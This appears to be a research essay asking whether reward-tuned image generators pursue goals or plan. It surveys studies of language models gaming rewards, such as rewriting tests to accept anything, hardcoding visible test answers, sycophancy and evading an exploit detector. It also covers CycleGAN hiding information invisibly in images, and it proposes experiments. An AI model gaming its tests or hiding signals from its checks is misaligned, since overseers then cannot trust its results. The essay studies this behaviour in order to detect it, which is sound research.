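Exploits can carry over between tasks in language models. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model called the Hacker to score highly with a fixed reward model. Some versions trained only on code gaming, which means passing programming tests by tricks such as writing the expected answers into the program. Their rate of sycophancy, or giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, rose from 36.2% to 58.7% without being rewarded. Training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%.

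These are large effects, but the comparison is with the model before reinforcement learning. A better control would be a model trained for as long on a reward it couldn't exploit, because reinforcement learning may encourage exploits more generally. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found substantially more reward hacking in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning, than in the closely related DeepSeek-V3. The Hacker also earned reward for getting past a second network meant to detect exploits, so it had direct training in evading a judge, which an ordinary tuned image generator doesn't get.

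Another explanation is that the model was already disposed to change this way. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that became misaligned on a wide range of questions after training on a narrow task. Activations recorded before that training could predict how well the model would do on particular questions afterward. The training also shifted activations in similar directions on the training prompts and the unrelated questions. This resembles how shared weights spread a style between image prompts, and it doesn't require the model to adopt a new goal.

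*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether an exploit can take another form. The models had to combine given numbers to reach a target and could edit both the solution file and the file that tested it. They first learned from about 15,600 worked examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 96% of cases, nearly always by rewriting the test to accept anything.

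The researchers then gave the models ordinary programming problems from HumanEval, with up to three visible tests and the rest hidden. The models cheated by writing answers to the visible tests into their programs. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share of cheating solutions among those that passed the visible tests rose from 4% to 41%. Some of this rise could have come from a loss of honest solutions, but the number of honest solutions would have had to fall by about 94% to explain all of it.

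Khalifa and colleagues also varied how much reward a cheating solution lost during training. Larger penalties reduced later cheating on HumanEval, from 38% to 15% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All these models went through reinforcement learning, so that alone can't explain the difference. They conclude that the models had generalized a disposition to exploit rewards. They also say reward hacking requires only a loophole, not a hidden agenda, and they leave open whether it generalizes beyond code. Both kinds of cheating produce code that passes a visible test without solving the problem, so they may be more closely related than painted numbers and white highlights.

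### Does a model of the evaluator come first?

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for signs that a language model understands its evaluator before exploiting it. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests and three known loopholes. At regular intervals, they showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how the model might exploit the tests. Other models rated the answers.

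| Ability or behavior | Training step at which it passed the threshold |
|---|---|
| Judging whether a solution is correct | 27 |
| Predicting what the tests will accept | 47 |
| Explaining how to exploit the tests | 103 |
| Cheating regularly | 164 |

The order suggests the model learned about the evaluator before exploiting it often. The researchers also found directions in the model's activations corresponding to the three abilities. Removing these directions reduced cheating by 26 percentage points and barely changed coding accuracy without an evaluator (0.61 to 0.59). The removal also increased ordinary failures, so its effect wasn't limited to cheating.

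Occasional exploits may still come before the model understands the evaluator. The researchers found that at step 40, 82% of the model's reasoning about cheating solutions treated them as correct. By step 200, only 14% did, and 74% acknowledged that the solutions were wrong. An early exploit could therefore have begun as a mistake that happened to earn reward, as in the proposed history of the painted numbers, and the model could have come to understand the evaluator later. A language model can express that understanding in words and use it while working out an answer. An image generator might never develop it, and its exploits would look the same either way.

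Another difference is that a single-image generator has no memory of earlier attempts, so it can't learn from a successful exploit as some language-model agents can. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that language-model agents with memory of earlier games tended to keep cheating once they had started.

### Repeating the experiments with image generators

No published study seems to have tested whether an exploit that an image generator learns on one task leads to a different exploit on another. Most of the language-model experiments could be adapted to image generators, except those that rely on asking the model questions or reading its reasoning.

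In the simplest version, the tester would tune two copies of the same base generator on counting prompts, with LLaVA as the reward model. For one copy, the tester would erase any lettering before LLaVA saw the image, so painted numbers would earn no reward. Both copies would get the same prompts and the same number of updates. The tester would then ask both for glass animals and count the images with misleading highlights. If the copy that had learned to paint numbers used misleading highlights more often, reinforcement learning in general couldn't explain the difference. As in the work of Khalifa and colleagues, erasing the lettering in only some images would show whether the effect grows with the amount of rewarded exploitation.

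General damage to the images could still produce extra highlights. To check for this, the tester should also count a flaw that was equally common in the base generator's images but doesn't mislead LLaVA. If the highlights appear because of their effect on the score, they should increase more than that flaw does.

A more demanding test would teach the generator about a weakness without rewarding it for exploiting that weakness. After tuning, both copies would go through ordinary training on captioned pictures. Some pictures would show normal cats with white highlights, with captions saying that LLaVA describes such cats as glass. The tester would then ask for a glass cat without mentioning LLaVA. Either copy might add highlights because the captions linked them with the word "glass", so only a difference between the copies would count as evidence. A generator that pursued LLaVA's score could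 use the information right away, whereas a sharpened sampler would not be expected to use it more than the other copy did. Current image generators may be unable to connect a fact in a caption with a reward from earlier training, so a negative result would again be weak evidence.

A tester could also look for the order of events that Beigi and colleagues found. The tester would save copies of the generator throughout tuning, then train probes on their activations to predict whether LLaVA would accept an image with the wrong number of animals. The images should contain no lettering, or the probes might only detect painted text. The tester should also run this test on the base generator, because its activations may already show which pictures are easy to miscount. If the predictions improved during tuning before painted numbers became common, the tester could remove the directions the probes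 use from the activations and see whether the generator stopped painting numbers but still followed ordinary requests for lettering.

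## Changing the reward after training

Replacing the reward model without retraining leaves a generator's habits and exploits unchanged. Psychologists use outcome devaluation to test whether an animal acts to get a result or only repeats what was once rewarded. They train the animal to produce a result, make that result worthless, and watch whether the behavior stops. The test is harder to run on an image generator than on a rat because, unlike the rat, a generator that isn't retrained has no chance to learn that the result has lost its value.

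### Rats that go off their food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, ran two experiments with hungry rats. The rats pressed a lever for one kind of food and received another kind regardless of what they did. One group then acquired an aversion to the food they had pressed for, and a control group to the free food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe the method as pairing eating with illness from an injection of lithium chloride. Finally, the rats had access to the lever again, but pressing it produced nothing. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the lever food pressed less than the controls.

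Both groups had developed an aversion to the food, and a later check found it about equally strong in each, so illness alone can't explain the difference. Pressing the lever also hadn't produced the food since the food became unpleasant. The rats seem to have combined two facts they had learned separately, that the lever gives this food and that this food is now bad. Psychologists call such behavior goal-directed. When a rat keeps pressing, they call it a habit, which the sight of the lever triggers regardless of the food's current value.

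Changing the reward after training can also reveal habits. In *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting*, rats had come to prefer a lever that gave saccharin over one that gave cocaine. An aversion to saccharin cut their intake from 26.9 to 4.3 ml but had no effect on their pressing when neither lever gave a reward. Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues (2023), in *Navigation through the complex world*, report that extensive training often has this result. But *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes rats that still pressed less after devaluation, even after 66 training sessions.

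Withholding the food during the test is essential because unpleasant consequences can weaken even a habit, so a test with food can't distinguish a habit from a goal. In *Stimulus control of habits*, the rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed as much as controls while no pellets came, but less than controls once the pellets returned. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* reports the same pattern in rats that had received amphetamine.

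A rat may also persist because it hasn't discovered the change. In earlier experiments that Balleine and colleagues review, rats that had been ill once after drinking sugar solution pressed the lever less only if they had tasted the solution again before the test. Rescorla, however, found an effect without the second taste. The 2005 study suggests why. Its thirsty rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. Illness immediately reduced the second action, which was closer to the drink, but the first declined only after the rats had tasted the drink again. Persistence is therefore poor evidence of habit unless the experimenter knows the animal has learned the reward's new value.

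### Adapting without planning

An animal that passes the test may not have planned either. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, describe three ways to choose an action. A model-free learner stores how well each action has paid. A model-based learner stores what leads to what and works out the consequences when it has to choose. Between them is the successor representation, which stores, for each situation, how often each later situation is likely to follow, counting distant ones less. The value of a situation is then

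value = sum over later situations of (expected visits × reward there).

If a reward changes, putting the new reward into this sum immediately gives the correct value, at least for the old behavior. If the route changes, the stored visits are wrong until the learner has taken the new route.

In 2017, Momennejad and colleagues showed people two sequences of pictures, one leading to $10 and the other to $1. The participants then saw only the later parts of the sequences again, with either the amounts or the routes swapped. In both cases, the starting picture that had led to $1 now led to $10.

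| Learner | Amounts swapped | Routes swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | Keeps the old choice | Keeps the old choice |
| Successor representation | Switches | Keeps the old choice |
| Model-based | Switches | Switches |

People adapted to changes in both reward amounts and routes, but did significantly better when the amounts changed. To test whether people had simply learned about amounts faster, the researchers added a reward to a situation that people had learned to avoid through their own earlier choices. Only an amount had changed, but people adapted about as poorly as they had to new routes. A successor representation predicts this, because it would contain few visits to the avoided situation. The researchers concluded that people use a mixture of stored predictions and a model.

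The classic rat experiments changed only the value of the food, so a successor representation could explain them. The same would be true of a generator, because the factor h, which determines a tilted generator's early steps, also combines the chances of later images with their rewards. In the earlier example with sharp and loose layouts, swapping the scores of photos and cartoons changes h to 19.2 for a sharp layout and 10.4 for a loose one, and the tilted share of loose layouts falls from 0.27 to 0.06. A generator that had stored the chances of later images and received the new scores could make this change without simulating any later steps.

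### Replacing the reward model and nothing else

The simplest version for a generator is to swap the reward model and leave the weights unchanged. The generator then has no information about the change, like the rats that had not tasted the sugar again. As with exploits, its images stay the same whether or not it has a goal, so the test can't show whether training fixed a goal in the weights, such as producing warm colors.

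Some systems use the reward while making an image. *RewardFlow* (2026) uses the gradients of several rewards to push a pretrained flow model's partial image toward higher scores at each denoising step. Replacing a reward would change these pushes immediately, without any change to the network's weights. The whole system would pass a devaluation test, but only because its designers put the reward into the sampling formula. Best-of-n selection would also pass, since a new scorer would keep different images. Passing therefore isn't enough to show that a network has acquired a goal, and a tester has to say whether they are testing the network alone or the network plus the procedure around it.

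### Announcing the change in the prompt

A tester could instead announce the change in the prompt, for example by asking for a bear and adding that cartoons, which used to score highest, now score nothing. If the generator then produced fewer cartoons, it might be responding to the devaluation or only following a prompt that mentions cartoons unfavorably.

In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) outline a devaluation experiment for AI agents, intended to compare theories of compulsive behavior. An agent would first learn by reward which response to give to each cue. The experimenters would then make the outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that it is worthless, and test the agent without feedback. They also suggest a useful control, a "told copy", which is the same model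 before training, given a written description of the training history it lacks. If the told copy behaves like the trained agent, reading the description could have produced the behavior.

For an image generator, the told copy is the base generator with the same announcement in its prompt. The comparison should use odds, because the same effect can change percentages by different amounts. Suppose the announcement lowers the base generator's share of cartoons from 20% to 10%, which divides the odds by 2.25. The same effect on a tuned generator that draws 80% cartoons would lower its share to 64%, a drop of 16 percentage points instead of 10.

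A larger drop in the tuned generator's odds would be more interesting, but tuning may simply have made it better at following prompts. To check this, the tester could make a second announcement, in nearly the same words, that cartoons score nothing with a critic who has never judged the generator's work. A generator that pursues its trained reward should respond more to the announcement about its own judge. Schulz and Scheuber add that the told copy must first show, on a separate task, that it can use such a description. Many image generators might fail that task, since captions rarely explain how someone will score a picture.

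### Resuming training under a new reward

A tester could let the new reward affect the generator by reversing the reward, resuming tuning and measuring how quickly the cartoons disappear. But this resembles the rat test in which the food returns, where even habits weaken. Any generator that can still learn should eventually change, so the evidence would have to come from how quickly it changes.

Speed depends heavily on how common the old behavior has become. Consider a generator with one adjustable number, the log odds of drawing a cartoon. If p is the share of cartoons, simple reinforcement changes that number at a rate proportional to

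p × (1 − p) × difference in reward.

The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99, because the generator then rarely draws the photos that training could now reinforce. By this calculation, going from 99% cartoons to 50% takes about 17 times as long as going from 80% to 50%. The calculation represents the generator as a single number, yet the slow change would look like a habit that had hardened with long training. If training divides the scores by their standard deviation, as DDPO does, the ratio falls to about 7, so the apparent strength of the habit depends on a detail of the update.

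Sampling lengthens the delay. When 99% of the generator's images are cartoons, a group of 20 images for one prompt contains no photo 82% of the time. If the reward only distinguishes cartoons from photos, all the images in such a group get the same score and provide no training signal.

Zheng and colleagues found their training method, DiffusionNFT, between 3 and 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO across four tasks. The same generator could therefore seem more flexible when retrained with DiffusionNFT than with Flow-GRPO. Their formulas also show why a reversal need not reveal a goal. DiffusionNFT treats each score as the chance that an image belongs to a positive set rather than a negative one. The ideal update is calculated only from the images and their scores, and it follows the difference between the two sets. Reversing every score swaps the sets, so for the same current generator the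 ideal update points in exactly the opposite direction.

These experiments started from a base generator and measured how fast it learned. They didn't reverse a reward that the generator had already learned, and no published study seems to have done that to test an image generator for goals.

A more careful version would follow Schulz and Scheuber's proposal to train one copy of the agent briefly and an identical copy at length. With image generators, the tester should then choose prompts on which both copies draw the same share of cartoons, to remove the head start in the calculation above. The tester should also reset or match the running statistics that affect later updates, along with any stored training examples. A third copy should go through the long training with scores unrelated to its images, in case long training makes any network slower to change. The copies' weights would still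 be arranged differently, so the same update could affect one copy's cartoons much more than another's.

An experiment closer to the original would change the reward for one kind of prompt and test the generator on another. The tester could penalize cartoons on landscape prompts only, stop training, and then ask for animals. If the generator drew fewer animal cartoons than before, it might have learned that cartoons are no longer rewarded. But shared weights could also carry the change from landscapes to animals, just as they spread a look across unrelated prompts, so this result would be likely under both descriptions.

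Schulz and Scheuber expect behavior alone to reveal little about whether a system has goals, because a system can solve a simple devaluation task in many ways. They give more weight to a test that silences the pathway linking a cue directly to a response and checks whether sensitivity to the outcome returns. Mugan and colleagues cite studies of a similar intervention in rats, in which disrupting the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in habits, kept actions sensitive to devaluation. Running this test on a machine requires separable components for goals and habits, which nobody has identified in an image generator.

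### Making the reward an input

The last version gives the generator target reward scores as part of its input. In *MIRO*, Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues (2025) scored about 16 million training images with seven reward models, which covered qualities such as beauty, human preference and match with the caption. They then trained a small flow model to produce images from a caption and a list of target scores. A user can change the targets without changing the weights.

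Every target defaults to its maximum of 1. One test lowered the aesthetic target to 0.625 and kept the other six at 1.

| | Aesthetic rating | GenEval | Counting | Position | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same size of model, no target scores | 4.96 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| All targets at 1 | 6.28 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 1.11 |
| Aesthetic target at 0.625 | 5.24 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 1.18 |

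Lowering one reward setting after training removed about four-fifths of the gain in aesthetic score over the ordinary model, and the pictures became more accurate. Beauty and accuracy evidently compete. A version trained only on the aesthetic score reached 6.65 on that measure but only 0.33 on GenEval.

This is the clearest case of an image generator immediately changing what it draws when the stated reward changes, but it is weak evidence of a goal. The model learned from labeled pictures, much as it learned from captions, and never received a reward for its own images. A target of 0.625 also specifies a certain level of beauty. If beauty no longer counted, a generator pursuing the other six scores could produce pictures with any level of beauty.

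Dufour and colleagues also show that their way of strengthening the targets corresponds to sampling from a tilted distribution:

p(x) ∝ p(x | high targets) × [P(high targets | x) / P(low targets | x)]^ω,

where ω sets the strength. Changing the targets changes the tilt. A generator of this kind can therefore be a whole family of sharpened samplers, with the targets selecting which one to use.

A test that used descriptions absent from training would be harder to pass, but success could still have a simple explanation. Suppose a generator was trained with a weight of 0 or 1 on a reward for cartoons. It draws 20% cartoons at 0 and 83% at 1, so raising the weight by 1 multiplies the odds of a cartoon by about 20. A weight of −1 reverses the reward and was absent from training. A network that had learned a linear relation between the weight and the log odds would still pass this test by extrapolating,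 because it would divide the odds by 20 and draw about 1% cartoons.

New combinations can at least show whether a generator reuses old solutions. Carvalho and colleagues describe an experiment by Tomov and colleagues in which people practiced several tasks with different rewards and then faced a new one. They tended to reuse whichever practiced strategy paid best on the new task, even when a better one existed. A similar test for generators needs an image type that is never the best during training but becomes the best under a new description:

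| | Texture score | Realism score | Both scores added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil painting | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Photo | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Pencil drawing | 7 | 7 | 14 |

A generator trained to maximize texture alone or realism alone would learn to make oil paintings for texture and photos for realism. If it were then asked to maximize both, it would keep making those two if it reuses old solutions, but switch to pencil drawings if it pursues the stated reward. The exact tilt for the combined reward also favors pencil drawings, so a switch would rule out simple reuse but not a sharpened sampler.

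A better description would change what a feature achieves without naming the feature. If a generator paints numbers to mislead its reward model, the description might say that the reward model receives every picture with small details blurred. That would make the painted numbers useless without mentioning writing. The training descriptions should include blurring, so that the generator learns what the word means, but never together with counting. If the painted numbers disappeared while requested lettering on shop signs stayed, a learned link between blurring and less writing would not explain this well. Even then, the test would show only that the generator had learned a mapping from descriptions to images, which a sufficiently well-trained sharpened sampler could also have.

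### A system that sees its own pictures

All four versions struggle because a single-image generator never receives information about what its images achieve. *GenAgent* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds this step by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads text and images, to use an image generator as a tool. The model rewrites the user's request as a detailed prompt, then checks whether the resulting picture meets the request. If not, it identifies what is wrong and tries another prompt, for at most three rounds in training and two in the main tests. During training, it earned a reward if the final picture met every condition and a smaller one if each picture was better than the one before.

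The image generator, a fast version of FLUX.1-dev, stayed the same throughout. On GenEval++, a harder test of following instructions, its score rose from 0.325 to 0.561. Most of that gain came from rewriting the prompt once, before any feedback, which raised the score to 0.482. Looking at the picture and trying again added the remaining 0.079. On WISE, which tests world knowledge, feedback added only 0.02 of the total gain of 0.14. Feedback mattered most on a test of imaginative pictures, where it added 0.417 of the 0.753-point gain.

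Feedback lets a tester secretly replace the first picture with one that has a different flaw, such as the wrong color instead of the wrong number of clocks. If the next prompt corrects the color, the system is responding to the picture, because a fixed routine for improving prompts would make the same revision whichever picture it received. Jiang and colleagues' examples suggest that GenAgent would pass. In one, it detected that a green chameleon on brown leaves was not camouflaged and revised the prompt so that the colors would match.

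The tester could also change the route to the result by swapping the image generator, so that the same prompt produces a different picture. Jiang and colleagues trained GenAgent with FLUX.1-dev and then connected it to the stronger Qwen-Image, which scored 0.668 on GenEval++ alone and 0.725 with GenAgent. This resembles the swapped routes in the experiment with people, but better prompts may help any generator, so the system might not have adapted to the new one. To test for adaptation, the tester could use a generator that reliably draws the wrong thing for certain words and see whether the system learns to avoid those words within a session.

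If these tests found a goal, it would belong to the combined system or to the model that writes the prompts, because FLUX.1-dev still generates one image at a time.

A true devaluation test also needs a reward that can change during a session. *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards* (2025) describes a suitable system, RATTPO, which forms hypotheses about what an unfamiliar scorer favors, rewrites the prompt accordingly and uses the scores to guide the next rewrite. If a tester secretly swapped the scorer, the first rewrite would be as uninformative as a generator's images after a change of reward model, because the system would not yet have received a score from the new scorer. Ordinary trial and error could explain later rewrites, as it can in the rat test with food. To reproduce Adams and Dickinson's design, the tester would have to show the system how the new scorer rates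 some unrelated pictures, withhold all further scores, and see whether the next prompt drops what the old scorer had favored.

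## Images that prepare for a later step

A system that sees its own pictures can correct a mistake after making it, but planning would require it to shape the current picture because of what that picture will lead to. Some image generators put things into an image that become useful only in a later step. The best-understood example predates reward tuning of image generators, and ordinary training explains it.

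### Photographs hidden in maps

CycleGAN is a method for turning one kind of image into another without matched pairs to learn from. In the example studied most closely, a network F turns aerial photographs into street maps, and a network G turns maps into photographs. Two further networks, the discriminators, learn to tell generated images from real ones, and training pushes F and G toward images that the discriminators accept. Training also penalizes any difference between an image and its reconstruction after a round trip:

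cycle loss = |G(F(photo)) − photo| + |F(G(map)) − map|.

The penalty was supposed to make the map preserve the photograph's meaningful content. But an ordinary map doesn't record the color of a roof or the position of a tree. Many photographs therefore fit the same map, and no network could recover the right one from it.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained the two networks on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps and found that G recovered details that weren't visible in the generated maps. One photograph contained a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map showed plain gray there, but the dots reappeared in the right places in G's reconstruction of the photograph. The same happened with nearly every photograph they tried, and with other kinds of images. When they increased the contrast in blank-looking parts of the generated maps,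 a fine pattern appeared.

To find out where the information was, Chu and colleagues added random noise to the maps of 50 photographs and measured how much the reconstructions changed. The change was close to its maximum when the noise had a standard deviation of three of the 256 brightness levels, too little to see. JPEG compression destroyed the reconstruction, but smoother noise, in which neighboring pixels changed together, had little effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in the faint, fine pattern rather than in the visible map.

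They also edited a tree into a grass field in one copy of a photograph, and into a different spot in a second copy. Each edit slightly changed the map that F produced. When they added both changes to the original map, G generated both trees without unexpected flaws, so the two hidden additions combined almost linearly. But when they added one of these changes to an entirely different map, a tree didn't always appear, so the code evidently depends on the rest of the image.

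### Why gradients are enough

The hidden pattern looks like foresight because it does nothing for the map and helps only when G later rebuilds the photograph. A person who drew such maps would have to know how someone was going to read them. F doesn't need this knowledge, because the training program calculates the later effect for it. By the chain rule, the effect of F's weights on the reconstruction error is

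The effect of F's weights on the error is (effect of the rebuilt photo on the error) × (effect of the map on the rebuilt photo) × (effect of F's weights on the map).

The middle factor comes from G and measures how a small change to each pixel of the map would alter the rebuilt photograph. Each update uses this to strengthen whatever traces in F's maps help G rebuild the photograph, although F receives only a photograph and never runs G.

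A model with two numbers shows how a code can develop. Let a roof detail be +1 for a dot and −1 for no dot, with equal chances. F adds a × detail to the brightness of a map pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and G multiplies that trace by b to estimate the detail. The squared error is

(1 − ab)².

If either a or b is slightly above zero, raising the other reduces the error, so any accidental trace can grow into a code. The discriminator penalizes visible marks, so a stays small and b becomes large. With a = 0.01 and b = 100, the trace is invisible and the reconstruction is perfect. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 then adds b² × 0.01² = 1 to the average squared error, which is as bad as having no information about the dots.

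Chu and colleagues compare the hidden pattern to an adversarial example. They could make G produce a photograph of their choice by adjusting the pixels of almost any map, without visibly changing it. The cycle loss has a similar form to the objective of this attack, so training F resembles training a network to attack G. G also became easier to attack as training went on, because smaller adjustments were enough to produce a convincing result.

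*Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (2019) proposes adding noise to the translated image during training, before the second network reconstructs the original. In the two-number model, if the noise is as strong as the trace, even the best value of b leaves half the error. Reducing the error to a tenth requires a trace three times as strong as the noise, and a discriminator could detect that stronger trace more easily.

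Another intervention would test the gradient explanation directly. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a LessWrong post about language models, discusses stop-gradients, which prevent the training signal from passing backward through a chosen point. A tester could put one at the map. G could still learn to use traces that F happened to leave, but no update would strengthen those traces to help G. If the hidden pattern mostly disappeared, this would confirm that F produces it because training selected it for its later use.

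The training program computed the later effect, and F's weights store the result. F's maps would still contain hidden photographs if someone deleted G after training, so this is not planning, at least not by F.

### What CycleGAN implies for reward tuning

CycleGAN had no reward model and no base generator, so its networks are neither sharpened samplers nor tuned generators. Its hidden code is therefore not evidence that reward tuning leads to planning. The case does weaken one possible argument for planning, because if a tuned generator's images contained something useful only at a later stage, ordinary training could have put it there.

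Some reward-tuning methods come close to CycleGAN's round trip. *Co-Reinforcement Learning for Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2025) describes a reward in which one model captions the generated image and a formula compares that caption with the original prompt. The reward also measures how closely the image resembles a real one. *PromptEcho* (2026) rewards an image based on the probability a vision-language model assigns to the prompt's words when given that image.

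In *PromptEcho*, the model that reads the image is frozen, so it can't become more sensitive to a hidden code as G did. Many tuning methods also give the generator only one score per image, which carries much less information than a separate gradient for every pixel. An invisible code therefore seems less likely than in CycleGAN, though the turtles labeled "sixx" show that training can find a visible message that affects a frozen model's output. The risk is probably greater for methods that follow the gradient of the reward itself, such as the one Clark and colleagues used.

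A tester could easily repeat the noise experiment by adding noise of 3/256 to images from the base and tuned generators, then scoring them again. If the tuned images lost much more of their score than the base images, part of that score came from detail too faint to see. This result would identify a hidden exploit, but it wouldn't show whether the generator had planned it.

### A unit test for changing later inputs

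A better test for planning would make the current image affect what the generator receives next. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes two small tests of this kind, designed for learning algorithms in general, with systems such as news recommenders in mind. A recommender that has to predict clicks can improve by learning what its users like or by driving away the users who are hard to predict.

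They call an incentive present if the behavior would improve performance, and hidden if a learner would not pick up the behavior even with unlimited capacity and training. In their first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero. The best guess for each is zero, but guessing above 0.5 for one of them makes the other perfectly predictable in the next round. That guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round, so it reduces error in the long run only if the other number's variance is larger than the error it adds.

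The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. After cooperating, it earns ½ if it now defects and 0 if it cooperates again. After defecting, it earns −½ for defecting again and −1 for cooperating. Defecting therefore gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round. A learner that always defects averages −½, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues set the learning algorithm to count only the current reward, so a learner that mostly cooperated failed the test.

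| Training method | Result in the prisoner's dilemma | With context swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient, current reward only | Almost always defects | Not needed |
| Population-based training, large population and short intervals | Often cooperates | Mostly defects |
| Second policy gradient that adds up rewards over several rounds | Cooperates more | Mostly defects |
| Q-learning, current reward only | Mostly cooperates in 10 of 30 runs | No run mostly cooperates |

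Population-based training runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The comparison between learners used only the reward from the last round of each interval, yet it favored cooperation. A learner that has been cooperating gets 0 in that round, while one that has been defecting gets −½, so the training copies the cooperator even though every ordinary update pushed it toward defection.

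Q-learning failed for a different reason. It averages the reward that followed each move. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defection would average 0 and cooperation −½. But a learner tends to repeat its moves, so most cooperation follows cooperation and earns 0, while most defection follows defection and earns −½. The averages therefore reflect both the effect of a move and the circumstances in which the learner usually makes it. Q-learning failed only when given a specially chosen starting state and one artificial memory of a bad result from defection; otherwise, it always came to defect.

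Both failures can occur in a learner that does not plan ahead. In the first, a selection process outside the learner favored behavior that increased later rewards. In the second, the learner treated a correlation as a causal effect.

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. They train several learners in separate copies of the environment and rotate the learners among the copies after each step, so if one learner cooperates, another gets the benefit. This brought cooperation close to the level of the plain learners in most settings, though cooperation still reached 20% with a small population and very short intervals.

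Context swapping worked less well in a simulated news service with ten types of users and ten types of articles. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce these changes. The researchers think it is unsuitable when the copies of the environment drift apart, because the best behavior may then differ between copies.

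### A payoff table for pictures

A tester could adapt the test to image generators by using a blue border that lowers a picture's score by 2 points. If a picture has the border, the next prompt is easy, such as a single apple. Otherwise, the next prompt is hard, such as seven clocks, and the next picture scores 5 points lower.

| | Current picture without a border | Current picture with a border |
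|---|---|---|
| Previous picture had no border, so the prompt is hard | 4 | 2 |
| Previous picture had a border, so the prompt is easy | 9 | 7 |

In a long series, a generator that never draws borders averages 4 points per picture, and one that always draws them averages 7. In a series of two that starts with a hard prompt, the best choice is to draw a border only on the first picture, for a total of 11 instead of 8.

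Suppose the generator initially puts a border on 10% of its pictures, and training credits each picture only with its own score. For the first prompt, the average score is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.8. A bordered picture is 1.8 points below average and a plain one is 0.2 above it, so training makes borders rarer. If training instead credits the first picture with the total for both, and the second has no border, the average total is 8.3. A bordered first picture is now 2.7 points above average, so training makes borders more common.

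Ordinary reward tuning uses the first kind of credit. In *UniGRPO* (2026), a model writes out some reasoning and then makes one image, and the only reward arrives when the image is finished. The episode ends there, so nothing that happens later can affect the update. If the training prompts also come from a fixed list, the image can't affect them, so training gives the generator no incentive to give up score now for a later gain. If such a generator draws no borders in the test, that is very little evidence about whether it pursues reward on the current image.

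A generator trained on pairs of pictures should draw the borders, but so should a sharpened sampler for pairs. For the first picture, the tilt multiplies exp(its own score/β) by the factor h, which here accounts for the next picture's score. At β = 1, a border multiplies the first factor by e⁻² and the second by e⁵, which raises the odds of a border from 1:9 to about 2.2:1, a probability of 69%. No picture follows the second, so only the factor e⁻² applies and the share of borders falls to 1.5%. If the prompt states each picture's place in the series, the tilt produces borders at the start and drops them at the end, just as a planner would.

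A positive result after this training would show that training across pictures can produce a generator that sacrifices some of its score on one picture for higher scores later. It would not show that the generator works out the consequences when it draws the first picture. As a control, the tester should train another copy on the same mixture of easy and hard prompts, but choose them without regard to the borders. If that copy drew just as many borders, their effect on the next prompt couldn't be the reason.

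Borders from a generator trained only on single pictures would be much more surprising, but the tester would first have to check the training for leaks. A company might tune several versions on single pictures and keep the one with the highest average score in live use. If pictures affected users' next requests, a version that drew borders could be chosen with an average of 7 against 4, even though each update had discouraged borders. The same kind of outside selection made population-based training fail. Context swapping could check for this selection effect by sending each version's improved prompts to a different version.

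*Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS*, a LessWrong post by one of the unit test's creators, points out that the test evaluates learning algorithms, not finished models. To test a finished language model, the post suggests either explaining the payoffs in the prompt or continuing training in the test environment with credit only for the current reward. It also warns that a model may cooperate because it imitates people who do. An image generator could similarly be imitating illustrated instructions or comic strips, in which early pictures set up later ones.

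Continued training would avoid mentioning borders in the prompt, but it has a particular weakness for image generators. If the generator gets credit only for the current picture, and pictures are compared only with others for the same prompt, the updates contain no information about how borders affect the next prompt. Without a memory, the generator would have no other way to learn that borders lead to more reward later.

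### Training on several pictures

Some recent systems train on series of images, though none was built to test for planning. In *MT-EditFlow*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained image editors to carry out three instructions in a row, each applied to the previous result. Their method averages the instruction-following scores over the three edits and gives all three images the same credit, so an early image gets credit if later edits succeed. For the editor FLUX.1-Kontext-dev, the instruction-following score at the third edit rose from 16.61 to 22.90.

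The score for the first edit also rose, from 59.97 to 62.24, so there is no sign that the editor made early images worse to improve later ones. A good first edit also makes the next one easier, so there was little to gain from doing that. Krueger and colleagues call such incentives compatible. A test with compatible incentives can't show whether a system would accept a worse result now for a better one later. Training on single edits alone also improved overall results at the third edit, though training on longer series improved them more.

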